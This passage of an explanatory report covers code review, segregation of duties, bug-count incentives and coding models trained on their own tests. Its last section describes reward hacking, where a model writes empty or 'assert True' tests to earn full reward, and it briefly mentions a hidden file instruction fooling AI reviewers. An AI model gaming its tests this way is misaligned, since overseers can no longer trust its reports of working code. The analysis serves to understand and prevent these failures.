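These figures leave out the time developers spend dealing with the independent team. At Goddard, Page had expected this to take 10% of the development effort. The developers' own costs were in fact about 30% above average, which he blamed partly on other problems. Wallace and Fujii explain that programmers may have to teach the checkers about the system and respond to mistaken error reports. They recommend hiring checkers who already know the field, concentrating on the most critical parts of the software and scrutinising every report before sending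 it. NASA's internal review of serious issues follows the last recommendation.

An independent team can also create conflict. Page called the Goddard experiment "a management headache", partly because the manager who monitored both teams had twice as many complaints and scheduling problems to handle. Easterbrook wrote in *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes* (1996) that NASA's IV&V still had problems with communication and coordination.

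The Air Force told the National Research Council's committee that IV&V had found errors everyone else would have missed, and that the mere presence of a capable team gave developers an incentive to do better work. But the further the team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. In response to worries about the schedule, Arthur and Nance argue that poor requirements are the leading cause of failed and late projects, and that IV&V can catch them early. IV&V could plausibly prevent delays this way, but they don't compare the delivery dates of projects with and without it.

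According to Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), NASA placed the Shuttle's IV&V staff alongside the developers so that they could talk informally as well as through official channels. Close contact speeds up feedback and gives the IV&V staff knowledge they would otherwise lack, but it also makes them more likely to adopt the developers' misunderstandings. They can limit this risk by writing down the expected answers before they talk to the developers.

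## Segregation of duties: why the author of a change may not approve it

Under segregation of duties, no one may both make a change and approve it. The approver can therefore block the change, whereas NASA's independent verification team can only recommend against going ahead with a project, and the project's managers decide. The rule comes from accounting, where a clerk who can both enter and pay invoices could invent a supplier and collect the money. If a second clerk has to authorise payments, the two would have to collude to steal this way.

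*A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide*, published by ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, lists four duties that a company should generally keep separate: holding assets, authorising transactions that affect them, recording those transactions, and verifying them. The separation is meant to prevent anyone from both committing and concealing an error or fraud in the course of their normal work.

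The same danger exists wherever a program handles money. The carrier's programmer could add a line of code that lets their own parcels travel free, and no clerk would see an odd payment. A second programmer who has to approve the change would probably ask what the line was for.

The protection this gives depends partly on who picks the reviewer. Suppose 1% of programmers would knowingly approve a fraud. If the company assigns a reviewer at random, a dishonest author has a 1% chance of getting a willing one. If the author can choose among 20 colleagues and knows them well enough to tell who would agree, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

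### One change from request to deployment

Suppose the carrier raises its weight limit, so that parcels up to 25 kg now cost 5 euros. In a controlled process, the change might go through six steps:

| Step | Who may do it | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The pricing manager | A ticket stating the change and the reason for it |
| Writing | A programmer, on a separate copy of the code | The version history, under the programmer's name |
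| Review | Another programmer | Comments attached to the code they read |
| Automated tests | A server that the programmer can't reconfigure | A log of the tests and their results |
| Approval | The reviewer or a manager, but not the author | A named approval with a date |
| Deployment | An operator, or software that accepts only approved code | A log showing which version went live, and when |

Companies often combine some of these steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes such a process in its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). Only people who didn't make a change can approve it. Approved changes then go live automatically, and the version history keeps a permanent record of them.

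The records matter because auditors usually review a change long after it was made. Sathyanarayanan (2023), in *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, warns against giving approvals in chat messages, which some organisations delete after 60 to 90 days. He also advises auditors not to rely only on a sample of tickets. A programmer who makes an unauthorised change is unlikely to open a ticket for it, so the auditor needs a complete list of the changes that went live.

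### What the rules require

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of listed companies to report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The section affects programmers and code review, though it mentions neither, because a program that calculates invoices also determines what goes into the accounts.

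Auditors and companies have developed much more detailed practices from this general duty. In DZone's *Does the Rogue Developer Really Exist?*, a developer describes changing a small internal tool. Colleagues reviewed and approved the change, but Sarbanes-Oxley compliance still required another person to press the button to deploy it. The developer thought this protected the company against a rogue who didn't exist. The requirement for a second person comes from audit practice, not from the text of section 404.

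SOC 2 reports show a similar gap between text and practice. In these reports, an outside auditor assesses a service company's controls for the benefit of its customers, using criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Criterion CC8.1, a single sentence reproduced in Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details*, requires a company to authorise, design, test, approve and implement its changes, among other things, but it does not require different people to do these tasks.

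The AICPA adds "points of focus" to each criterion. Its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) says these may help managers design controls. In 2022, the AICPA revised the points but not the criteria. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that companies don't have to meet every point. But the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice tells companies in its *SOC 2 Academy* that auditors use the points to determine whether a company complies with CC8.1.

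Accountants also describe the 2022 revision differently. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* highlights segregation of duties, so that nobody can approve or test their own work. EY mentions only two new points on managing changes, one about software patches and one about resilience. Both accounts could be right, since the AICPA also reworded existing points. Taken literally, a ban on testing one's own work would add Glenford Myers's rule to auditors' checklists, and few software companies could follow it, because programmers write most unit tests themselves. In practice, it probably means that the author's own tests aren't enough.

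A company could therefore let programmers approve their own changes without contradicting the sentence in CC8.1, but it would have to persuade its auditor that another control served the same purpose. In *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, Sensiba, another audit firm, expects at least two people to take part in every code change.

Businesses that handle payment cards face more explicit rules. The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2024) requires them to review all custom software for security weaknesses before release. If the review is manual, at least one reviewer must know secure coding and not be the author, and management must approve the result. Someone formally responsible for releases counts as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a manual review can involve three people. A company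 may use automated review instead, which is exempt from these conditions.

Another requirement separates development roles from roles on the live system, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. The Council explains that two people would then have to collude to hide something. Firms with few staff may let one person hold several roles if they add other safeguards, such as separate accounts with different rights.

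The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. If the carrier were a bank, the pricing manager who requested the new limit couldn't approve the change either. Because the Commission wrote "functions" rather than "people", another programmer on the author's team might not be independent enough on a strict reading.

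The Commission also requires firms to review source code, but the article doesn't specify who must do it. In an emergency, firms may approve a change after making it, provided they have procedures for documenting and reassessing it. *Speeding Up Software Delivery With Effective Change Management* (Bass and Haskins-Hafer, 2018) similarly recommends taking emergency changes through the normal process afterwards. Until then, a single engineer may have written and released code that nobody else has read.

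### How software enforces the rule

Most teams keep their code in a repository, a shared store that records every version. The main branch holds the version that customers will use. A programmer works on a separate branch and then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to inspect the change before it joins the main branch.

An administrator can protect the main branch so that the repository service blocks a change until, for example, one other person has approved it and the automated tests have passed. The carrier's programmer could not then merge an unapproved change. Teams can also set the service to cancel an approval whenever the author adds more code. Otherwise a dishonest programmer could get approval for the new weight limit and then add the line about free parcels.

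Sathyanarayanan writes that many companies weaken this arrangement by letting engineers edit the protection settings. An engineer can then set the number of required reviewers to zero and merge a change alone. If the engineer restores the setting a minute later, an auditor who looks only at the current settings will find nothing wrong.

He recommends limiting the number of people who can change the settings, alerting all administrators when anyone does, and requiring a second administrator's approval. He also suggests checking the repository's log every month or quarter for unauthorised merges. Auditors should also study the record of users added and removed during the period, since someone may have had administrator access for only an afternoon.

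These remedies apply segregation of duties to the settings as well as the code. Bass and Haskins-Hafer observe that in an automated process, the integrity of the pipeline, the software that tests and deploys each change, stands in for segregation of duties. They want the engineers who maintain the pipeline to be a separate group from the developers who use it. But someone must be able to repair the pipeline when it breaks, so it is easier for a company to make one-person bypasses rare and visible than to make them impossible.

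Some companies rely on detection instead. Sensiba lists alerts about code changes and deployments as one of four main methods, alongside enforced reviews, enforced approval of releases, and keeping developers out of the live system. Alerts let a small team work quickly, but unauthorised code may already be running by the time somebody reads the alert.

### What reviews find, and whether boards do better

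Reviewers find faults, but most of their comments concern other things. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius, 2009) classified the defects that reviewers had found in industrial and student code. About three quarters didn't affect the program's visible behavior, but correcting them made the code easier to understand or change. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird, 2013) studied reviews at Microsoft. Developers there reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only a small share of their comments were about defects, and those were mostly minor logic errors. Reviewers' biggest difficulty was understanding the change.

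Neither study counted the faults that reviewers had missed. Reviewers often notice small slips like a wrong comparison sign in the parcel program, but judging whether the price list supports the comparison takes the kind of understanding that Bacchelli and Bird found hardest.

Many large companies add a change advisory board, a group outside the team that approves changes before they go live. The research group DORA examined these boards in its 2019 *State of DevOps* report, using a survey of about 1,000 people who worked in software. It looked for statistical links between how their organisations approved changes and how well they delivered software, measured partly by the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause trouble in the live system and need fixing.

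DORA found that approval by a board or senior manager was associated with worse delivery performance, with no evidence of a lower change fail rate. It argues that slow approvals lead teams to save up changes and release them in large, riskier batches, and reports that its survey data supported this explanation. It also points out that people far removed from a change may not understand its consequences. DORA recommends peer review within the team, recorded in the tools the team works in, together with automated tests.

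The survey can't establish that the boards caused the poor results. Respondents reported on their own organisations at a single point in time, and DORA notes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. That alone would make boards more common where changes fail often. The finding still weakens the case for boards as a way to prevent faults, because the survey found no sign of that benefit.

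The DORA research measured speed and failures, however, not fraud. A board member who doesn't know the programmer may judge the code poorly but is also less likely to do them a favour. The European rule on independent functions makes more sense as a protection against favours than as a way of finding faults.

### An approved change can still be wrong

Bass and Haskins-Hafer name two main risks in changing software. Someone may put an unauthorised change into the live system, or an authorised change may not work properly. Segregation of duties mainly guards against the first. ISACA's *What Every IT Auditor Should Know About Proper Segregation* makes a similar distinction, linking a lack of segregation to fraud and recommending rigorous testing and quality control against coding errors that programmers miss in their own work.

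The carrier's new weight limit shows why the distinction matters. If the programmer adds a line that gives one customer free delivery, the reviewer can see that the ticket doesn't mention it, even without knowing what "up to" means. If the programmer instead misreads the price list again and charges 5 euros only below 25 kg, a customer with a 25 kg parcel will pay 9 euros instead of 5. A reviewer who reads the list the same way will approve the change in good faith. The ticket, the tests, the approval and the deployment log will all be in order, so an auditor would have no reason to object.

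A reviewer may be less likely than a separate tester to catch a misread specification. If half of all readers misread a sentence in the specification, in this case a price list, a tester who works from it has a 50% chance of misreading it the same way and confirming the faulty program. A reviewer may read only the code and the author's summary, such as "charge 5 euros below 25 kg", and find that the two match, even if they would have understood the price list correctly.

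The carrier could reduce this risk with the records it already keeps. The pricing manager, who knows what the new limit is supposed to mean, could write the expected price of a 25 kg parcel in the ticket before the programmer starts work. This adds only one line to the ticket, but none of the rules above requires it.

### Whether an AI agent can be the second person

AI agents can now pick up a ticket, write the code, test it and open a pull request. Randall, a software developer, argues in his August 2026 essay *Someone still has to sign it* that this causes less trouble for auditors than people expect. He says standards such as SOC 2 control how changes are approved, not who writes them. An auditor wants one named person to be responsible for the change and another for its approval. Several agents sharing an account would not meet this requirement, because nobody would be answerable for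 what they did. Similarly, the European Commission's rules require financial firms to limit shared accounts and keep users identifiable.

According to Randall, GitHub, the largest repository service, has built the rule into its coding agent. The agent can't approve or merge its own pull request, and the developer who gave it the task can't approve the result either. Otherwise the carrier's programmer could tell an agent to add the free parcels and then approve the change as if somebody else had written it. These limits still depend on branch protection settings. Randall noted that GitHub used the same permission for submitting and merging code, so without that protection an agent that could submit code could also merge it.

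There is more disagreement about agents as reviewers. In 2025, GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* said that the developer who presses the merge button remains accountable. It also listed judgements that models couldn't yet make, such as how to divide up a system. Models have improved a lot since then, but better models wouldn't settle who is accountable. P-SSCRM's *P.4.1 Security code review*, part of a framework for securing the software supply chain, asks for peer review of AI-generated code as well. It calls manual review by another programmer essential for finding deliberately planted weaknesses and treats automated tools as a supplement.

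The payment card standard is more permissive. It accepts automated review, and only manual review must be done by someone other than the author. A company could plausibly argue that an AI reviewer is an automated tool, but it would still have to separate roles so that only approved changes reach the live system. An AI review wouldn't by itself provide that separation.

Using a second copy of the same model as the reviewer is weak protection against both risks that Bass and Haskins-Hafer describe. An engineer who instructs both copies can get a harmful change approved without colluding with anyone. Even if different people run the copies, an attacker who hides an instruction in a file that both read may fool both. The protection is also weak against honest mistakes, because the second copy may misread the specification in the same way as the first, even in a new conversation.

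A second copy can still be useful as an extra check. In GitHub's interviews, developers who had Copilot review their code before submitting it reduced the back-and-forth with human reviewers by about a third. GitHub sells Copilot, and the reduction came from catching trivial problems such as missing tests.

Some teams already merge changes without a person approving each one. Dependabot, for example, is a tool that proposes updates to the outside libraries a program uses, and teams can have its changes merged automatically once the tests pass. Randall argues that a person still approves these changes, but only once, by writing the rule that lets them through. He thinks companies might eventually approve agents' work in the same way, by approving the process and measuring how many faults escape it, though he has little confidence in this prediction. Library updates are a narrow class of change,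 and other users of the library will often have run the same code, whereas only the carrier will run its pricing code.

Having a person approve each merge may not help much either if that person stops reading the changes. Randall imagines a reviewer who receives 200 machine-written changes a week, of which one in 500 is wrong. The reviewer would see a bad change about once every two and a half weeks and would learn to expect good ones. As the model improved, the reviewer would become less attentive. Randall draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which cites research showing that people can't keep watching for rare events much longer than half an hour. The PCI Security Standards Council also warns that reviewing is tiring and works best on small amounts of code.

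Randall also expects approvers to be blamed for failures but not credited for successes, so that the job ends up with whoever is least able to refuse it. He suggests limiting how much anyone reviews, having reviewers keep writing code, and having two people ask set questions about the riskiest changes. He calls these partial remedies and reports no trials of them. Auditors would find it hard to judge whether the remedies were working, because the log shows the same approval whether the reviewer studied the change or only clicked the button.

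## What happened when testers and developers were paid by bug counts

Testers, like other approvers, gain little by looking hard if managers blame them for every failure but give no credit for problems caught. Many managers have tried to change this by counting the bugs each tester reports and using the count to decide raises, promotions and bonuses. Some have also held each bug against the developer who wrote the code. Financial independence doesn't prevent the problems these incentives can cause, because a test team with its own protected budget can still pay its members by the bug.

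### What managers hoped to measure

Good testers should find many bugs and careful programmers should make few, so bug counts seem to measure how well both do their jobs. Kaner and Bond (2004) report in *Software Engineering Metrics* that people have also used bug counts to judge a product's quality, its readiness for release and, in lawsuits, whether the company that made it was negligent. In each case the count is a surrogate, an easily measured number used in place of something harder to measure.

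Kaner had already argued against the practice in *Don't Use Bug Counts to Measure Testers*, a 1999 article in *Software Testing & Quality Engineering* magazine, using two cases from his own projects. In one, management was eager to ship an unreliable product, and Kaner asked a talented tester to look only for faults serious enough to stop the release. This tester reported as few as four bugs a month, while the other eleven testers reported perhaps 25 to 150 each. But the group delayed the release for six months by finding at least one fault that serious every week, and in most weeks this tester found one, often the only one.

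On the other project, two testers found surprisingly few bugs in a risky part of the program. Kaner asked a senior tester to check their work. The senior tester found only about five more bugs in five weeks and reported that the two had tested well. The company shipped the product a day early and got few complaints. The counts were low because the code was good, but a manager who ranked testers by bug count would have put all three near the bottom.

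Bug counts also measure the number of reports, which can differ from the number of faults. In the parcel program, one wrong comparison could put 9 euros on the order form, the confirmation email and the invoice, and a tester could file one report about it or three.

### How people changed the numbers

In Microsoft's *Larry's rules of software engineering #2*, the developer Larry Osterman imagines a password box with a spelling error and a misaligned text field. Testers would normally put both problems in one report, but those whose performance reviews depend on bug counts have a reason to file two. Osterman considers this a minor nuisance. An article in Game Developer describes the same habit among games testers with weekly quotas, who compete for bugs and file a separate report for each symptom instead of one general report.

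A preference for easy bugs does more damage. Osterman's colleagues pointed out that a tester who finds four buffer overflows (faults that let a program write outside the memory set aside for it) in two weeks is probably worth more than one who finds 20 trivial bugs. Kaner adds that the count penalises testers for coaching a colleague, building a tool or investigating a failure before reporting it, because these take time away from finding the next bug.

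To discourage padding, managers may count only the reports that developers mark as "fixed". Testers then have a reason to contest any other resolution. In another of Osterman's illustrations, a tester complains that a new file belongs to the whole group of administrators instead of the administrator who created it. The developer replies that Windows is supposed to work that way. The tester demands a specification that says so, then files a bug against the developer's own specification for not mentioning the behavior.

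Such disputes are hard to settle because, as DevelopSense (2009) argues, "bug" is a label for an idea rather than a concrete thing. It can mean a missing feature, disappointing speed or an error message that is accurate but unhelpful. In Ministry of Testing's *I see no bugs / The Fresh Prince of testing* (2026), a tester recalls a real case from 2005, when a manager treated high bug counts as good for testers and bad for developers. The two groups ended up arguing about features that weren't in the requirements.

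Developers can lower the count without fixing anything. Hoffman (2000), in *The Darker Side of Metrics*, describes a company where someone closed 25 reports as duplicates of one new report, although they shared only the part of the program they concerned. At another, a manager publicly criticised anyone with more than five reported defects in a module. The project's 40 modules never again had more than 200 reported defects in total, and seldom had fewer. Developers and testers kept private "pocket lists" of the rest. Some testers withheld reports to befriend developers under pressure to lower their counts.

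Kaner and Bond saw a similar arrangement at a client's office. The staff wrote bugs on Post-it notes and kept them on the inside wall of a cubicle until someone fixed the bug or the official count was low enough to add more. This worked fairly well, except when notes fell off the wall at night and the janitor swept them away.

These are eyewitness reports by consultants, and Hoffman changed details and sometimes merged several companies to protect his clients. In most of his cases, managers used the counts to follow a project's progress, not to set pay. The clearest exception is a company that lowered testers' ratings, and so their pay, for not finding enough defects quickly enough. In Microsoft's *If you measure something, people will change their behavior* (2010), the developer Raymond Chen retells a friend's account of a colleague who reassigned bugs to teammates late at night, before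 a program collected the figures at 4am.

### Ten hours and two kinds of bug

All of this can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the carrier pays a bonus of 10 euros per bug, and a tester there has ten hours. A shallow bug, such as a misspelt label, takes half an hour to find and report, and fixing it is worth 20 euros to the carrier. A deep fault that occasionally causes customers to be billed twice takes eight hours to find, and fixing it is worth 2,000 euros.

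| How the tester spends the time | Bugs reported | Bonus | Value to the carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours on shallow bugs | 20 | 200 euros | 400 euros |
| Eight hours on the deep fault, two on shallow bugs | 5 | 50 euros | 2,080 euros |

The tester loses 150 euros by doing the more valuable work. If the bonus were cut to 1 euro per bug, shallow bugs would still pay better, at 20 euros against 5. The carrier could pay extra for serious faults, but the bonus for the deep bug would have to exceed the 160 euros the tester could earn by finding 16 shallow ones in the same eight hours. If half of such searches failed, it would have to exceed 320. Someone would also have to judge how serious each bug was, and Osterman's colleagues noted that companies often leave this to the tester.

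The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the general case in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employee divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. If an hour of either is equally tiring, the employee will put all their effort into the measured task when it earns any bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work for a fixed wage and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero. This would help explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure part of the work well.

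The result is less absolute when the two tasks compete less directly. In slightly simplified notation, the best bonus for an hour's worth of measured work is

α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²D)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. k is the number of hours taken from the unmeasured task for each hour the bonus adds to the measured one. The denominator reduces the bonus when chance has a large effect on the measurement (σ²) and the employee dislikes risk (r). D is how much the bonus must rise to get another hour of measured work.

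In the carrier's case, an hour on shallow bugs is worth 40 euros and an hour on the deep fault is worth 250 on average. If every extra hour on shallow bugs is taken from the deep search, k is 1 and the top line is 40 − 250 = −210, so the carrier shouldn't pay for shallow bugs at all. If k is only 0.1, the top line is 40 − 25 = 15, and a small bonus is worthwhile. The break-even point is 0.16, or about ten minutes lost from the deep search for each extra hour on shallow bugs. If the tester learned enough about the product from looking for shallow bugs to find deep ones more easily, k could be negative, and the case for a bonus would be stronger.

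Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The carrier could pay one tester by the bug and give another a fixed salary to look for deep faults, much as Kaner assigned someone to look only for faults that would stop the release. This would protect the search for deep faults, but the tester paid by the bug could still split one report into several.

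### Opposed and shared rewards

The example leaves out the developer, who may gain or lose when a tester files a report. If the tester always gets 10 euros per bug, the amount the two can gain by cooperating depends on the sum of their payoffs. Anyone who rewards one model for finding faults in another's code faces a similar choice.

| Tester | Developer | Sum | What the pair can gain from |
|---|---|---|---|
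| +10 | −10 | 0 | Nothing, so they dispute each report |
| +10 | −30 | −20 | Keeping bugs out of the database |
| +10 | +10 | +20 | Creating more bugs |

When the developer loses exactly what the tester gains from a bug report, the developer can't gain by paying the tester to withhold it, because the tester would want at least that amount. This arrangement rewards careful coding and hard searching, but it also rewards arguing over what counts as a bug. If the developer loses more than the tester gains, perhaps because a manager criticises people in public, both can benefit when the tester withholds the report. For example, if a report would earn the tester 10 euros and cost the developer 30, a favour from the developer worth 20 euros would leave both 10 euros better off than the report would. This may be why Hoffman's testers withheld reports, although the favour they wanted was friendship.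 The carrier may still get the bug fixed, but its managers have no record of it.

When testers and developers are both paid for each bug, the easiest way to earn money is to write new bugs. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Defect Black Market* (2008) describes a transport company in California that paid the tester and the programmer $10 each for every bug found and fixed. On the first day they earned $30 to $40 each. By the fourth day, the testers were running out of bugs to find, so developers and testers paired off over lunch. That afternoon developers released code with small mistakes, testers promptly found them, and the average bonus reached $120. One tester showed a developer how two mistakes in a new module would make 14 test cases fail, which would have earned them $140 each. The company cancelled the scheme before the developer had planted the mistakes.

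This is an anecdote about an unnamed company, from a column that offered readers $100 for tales of software disasters. It closely resembles a joke that was already familiar from a Dilbert cartoon, which blair (1998) recalls in a mailing-list post. In the cartoon, the boss offers $10 per bug and an employee goes off to write enough bugs to buy a minivan. The same post quotes another member's story about a consulting firm that made documenting and fixing bugs in its own programs a criterion for bonuses, after which the number of bugs documented and fixed rose about tenfold. Even if that figure is right, some of the rise could have come from people recording bugs that they would previously have fixed without mentioning.

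The stories describe real incentives, even if their details aren't true. Joel on Software's *Measurement* (2002) argues that programmers who earn credit for fixes do best by submitting buggy code and then repairing it. If managers penalise programmers for bugs, the programmers have a reason to hide them or avoid telling testers about new code.

One small scheme seems to have avoided these problems. In *Yet another experiment in motivating people to find and fix bugs* (2009), Raymond Chen describes paying testers out of his own pocket for each bug in his code that he fixed. He paid more for better bugs, which discouraged trivial reports. He could have saved money by rejecting valid reports, but the tester would have seen this and reopened them. He paid a few dozen rewards. Because he had volunteered to pay, his experience is weak evidence of how developers would behave if a manager imposed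 the same terms.

Some managers still defend paying programmers for each bug they find. *More Bugs, Please* (2018), by a manager who does this, argues that every bug found and fixed before customers see it improves the product's perceived quality. That is a good reason to want more reports of existing bugs. But the article defines a bug as something that "doesn't look right", a definition so broad that a company needs someone with no stake in the payments to decide which reports deserve one.

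### Counts for information only

A company could keep counting bugs but stop paying for them. The management scholar Robert Austin's 1996 book separates measurement meant to motivate people from measurement meant only to inform. Kaner and Bond also use his definitions of distortion and dysfunction. A measurement causes distortion if it leads employees to work on improving the figures instead of pursuing the organisation's goals. It is dysfunctional if they provide less value than they would have without it. A bonus that gets an idle tester to report 20 shallow bugs distorts the work but may still leave the carrier better off. The bonus is dysfunctional if the tester would otherwise have found the double-billing fault.

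Code Arcana's *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2018) summarises Austin as arguing that incentives will be dysfunctional whenever any important part of the work goes unmeasured. This claim is stronger than Holmstrom and Milgrom's result, which allows a small bonus when the tasks compete only a little for the worker's effort.

Bug counts can be informative. Chen regards the number of open bugs as a rough guide to how much work remains, as long as the mix of easy and hard bugs stays the same. Kaner would use counts midway through a project to compare two ways of testing the same part of a program. Programmers can also study their own mistakes in private. Osterman and his colleagues agreed that counts were interesting but couldn't be the only measure of a tester.

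It is hard to convince employees that managers will use the numbers only in this way. Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, points out that no number is inherently informational. The same figure can guide a schedule this month and a salary decision next month, and the system's designers can rarely prevent that. Unless trust is unusually high, employees will prepare for the possibility. They also treat whatever the company measures as a sign of what it values. A tester at Microsoft worried at review time that they hadn't opened enough bugs that year.

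Hoffman's cases support Austin, since people hid and reclassified bugs even where the counts were only supposed to show whether a product was ready. Some companies used a statistical model to predict how many bugs testers would report each week. Hoffman heard of an 18-month project in which the reports matched the prediction exactly every week, which he considered impossible without manipulation. Combining a team's counts doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Kaner and Bond observe, the total then measures the team's manager.

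*Performance Assessment Metrics for Software Testers* (Kanij, Merkel and Grundy, 2012) surveyed 104 people from online testing groups, about half of whom had more than five years' experience. Respondents rated the number of bugs found as significantly less important than each of four other measures of a tester's performance: the severity of the bugs, the quality of the reports, the ability to argue for a fix, and the rigour of the planning and testing. The respondents were volunteers judging a measure that managers might apply to them, so their ratings show what they considered fair or useful. The survey didn't test whether better testers find more bugs.

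At Microsoft, the testing specialist James Whittaker proposed judging testers by how much they improve the developers they work with. He advised managers to abandon bug leader boards, or at least not to base bonuses on them. Kaner and Bond proposed that a manager read a sample of each tester's reports, try to reproduce the failures and check whether the tester had investigated them properly, then rate other tasks such as test planning separately. This would catch a tester who split one fault into three reports, but it takes far longer than looking up a bug count in a database. In 2004 they didn't know of anyone who had fully adopted this method, and they expected that it too would distort people's work if the scoring allowed only one way of doing a task well.

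## When a model is rewarded for passing tests it wrote itself

Good tests are expensive, so developers of coding models may be tempted to let a model write its own during training. Rewarding the model for passing those tests can accidentally give it an incentive to write easy ones, just as programmers would have if a manager paid them for passing tests they wrote themselves.

### The training loop

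When a model grades itself, reinforcement learning for code repeats five steps:

1. The model reads a task, such as the carrier's price list with a request for a pricing function.
2. It writes a program and some tests.
3. A computer runs the program on the tests.
4. The result becomes a reward, usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
5. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make rewarded answers more likely.

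The model usually makes several attempts at each task, and the software compares them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describe a common method called GRPO. Leaving out a small constant, it gives attempt i, with reward rᵢ, an "advantage" of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all attempts at the task. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

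In ordinary training the tests come from outside. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) defines the usual reward for a program C, given a trusted set T* of inputs Iⱼ and correct outputs Oⱼ:

R(C, T*) = 1 if Exec(C, Iⱼ) = Oⱼ for every j, and 0 otherwise

Exec(C, Iⱼ) is what the program C returns for input Iⱼ. When a model is graded only by its own tests, the reward becomes R(C, T), where the model wrote both the program C and the set of tests T. The carrier's price list influences what the model writes but doesn't appear in the formula, so the reward measures whether the program agrees with the tests, not whether either is right.

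### Why empty tests earn the full reward

No answer can earn more than 1. If T is empty, the condition "for every j" holds automatically, because there is no test to fail. Any program then earns 1, even one that charges 9 euros for every parcel. A test that can't fail has the same effect. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Python line "assert True", which passes whatever the program does.

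A model rewarded for passing its own tests can earn the full reward of 1 every time by writing tests that check nothing. Honest testing can at best match this. If 70% of the model's programs are right and its tests expose every mistake in the rest, it earns 0.7 on average.

Developers can add rules, but the model can satisfy them without testing properly. It can meet a requirement for five tests by trying five light parcels, and a requirement for varied inputs by running its program and copying the outputs as the expected answers. Developers could also reward tests that fail on slightly altered copies of the program. That would rule out "assert True", but not tests with copied answers, which also fail on the altered copies. None of these rules makes the reward depend on the price list.

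### A model that never cheats

Suppose a model always writes serious tests but misreads 20% of its tasks. In 90% of those, its tests repeat the misreading, and in the other 10% they expose it. Assume that it makes no other mistakes. Out of 100 tasks, it earns the reward for the 80 it solves correctly and for 18 of the 20 it misreads. Its developers see a pass rate of 98%, although only 80% of the programs are right.

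Training can then strengthen the misreading. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at the parcel task and writes the same faulty program each time. Nine attempts include a test that expects 9 euros at 20 kg, and one includes a test that correctly expects 5. The mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so each of the nine gets an advantage of about +0.33 and the tenth gets −3. The effects on the program cancel out because it is the same in all ten attempts. But the correct test becomes less likely, so the share of tests that repeat the misreading rises from 90% towards 100%. Once it reaches 100%, every advantage is zero and nothing in the loop can correct the model.

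An attempt with a correct program and a correct test would earn 1, the same as the faulty attempts. This fits the experiment by Chauhan and colleagues, in which a model trained on answer keys from its own program almost never recovered from a planted misreading.

Changing how often the tests repeat the misreading, while keeping the misreading rate at 20%, shows what would help:

| Misread tasks whose tests repeat the misreading | Wrong programs rewarded, per 100 tasks | Wrong programs exposed, per 100 tasks |
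|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 18 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 2 | 18 |

Going from 90% to 50% nearly halves the number of wrong programs rewarded, and the tests expose five times as many. Halving the misreading rate with clearer task descriptions would reduce the number of wrong programs rewarded by about as much, to 9, but the tests would expose only one misreading.

One way to reduce the overlap is to give the tester better information than the programmer had. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), a model wrote a program from a short description, and a tester then wrote tests from a full specification. After the model repaired the code, it was checked against hidden tests written by hand. Having the specification helped, and splitting it into a checklist with one test per rule helped only a little more. For the parcel program, the specification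 might say "up to and including 20 kg", which would be much harder to misread.

### How realistic the 90% is

The 90% is an assumption, and the figure for ordinary mistakes is probably much lower. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid tests that models had written. Fifteen came from misunderstanding the described logic, and 28 checked for behaviour that the specification didn't require. A program will often fail a test of the second kind, because it is unlikely to implement the same invented requirement.

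Gupta and Joshi report a similar result from mathematics, where a model's most common answer to each problem served as the answer key. At the start of training, only 37% of the keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong key. The parcel task has only two prices to choose from, so a wrong answer is more likely to match a wrong key and be rewarded.

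Wrong answer keys do more harm when they match the model's own mistakes. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked that answers produced by models were wrong, then used them as keys to train models. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Those keys stayed fixed throughout training, but a model that writes its own tests can also change them to suit its programs.

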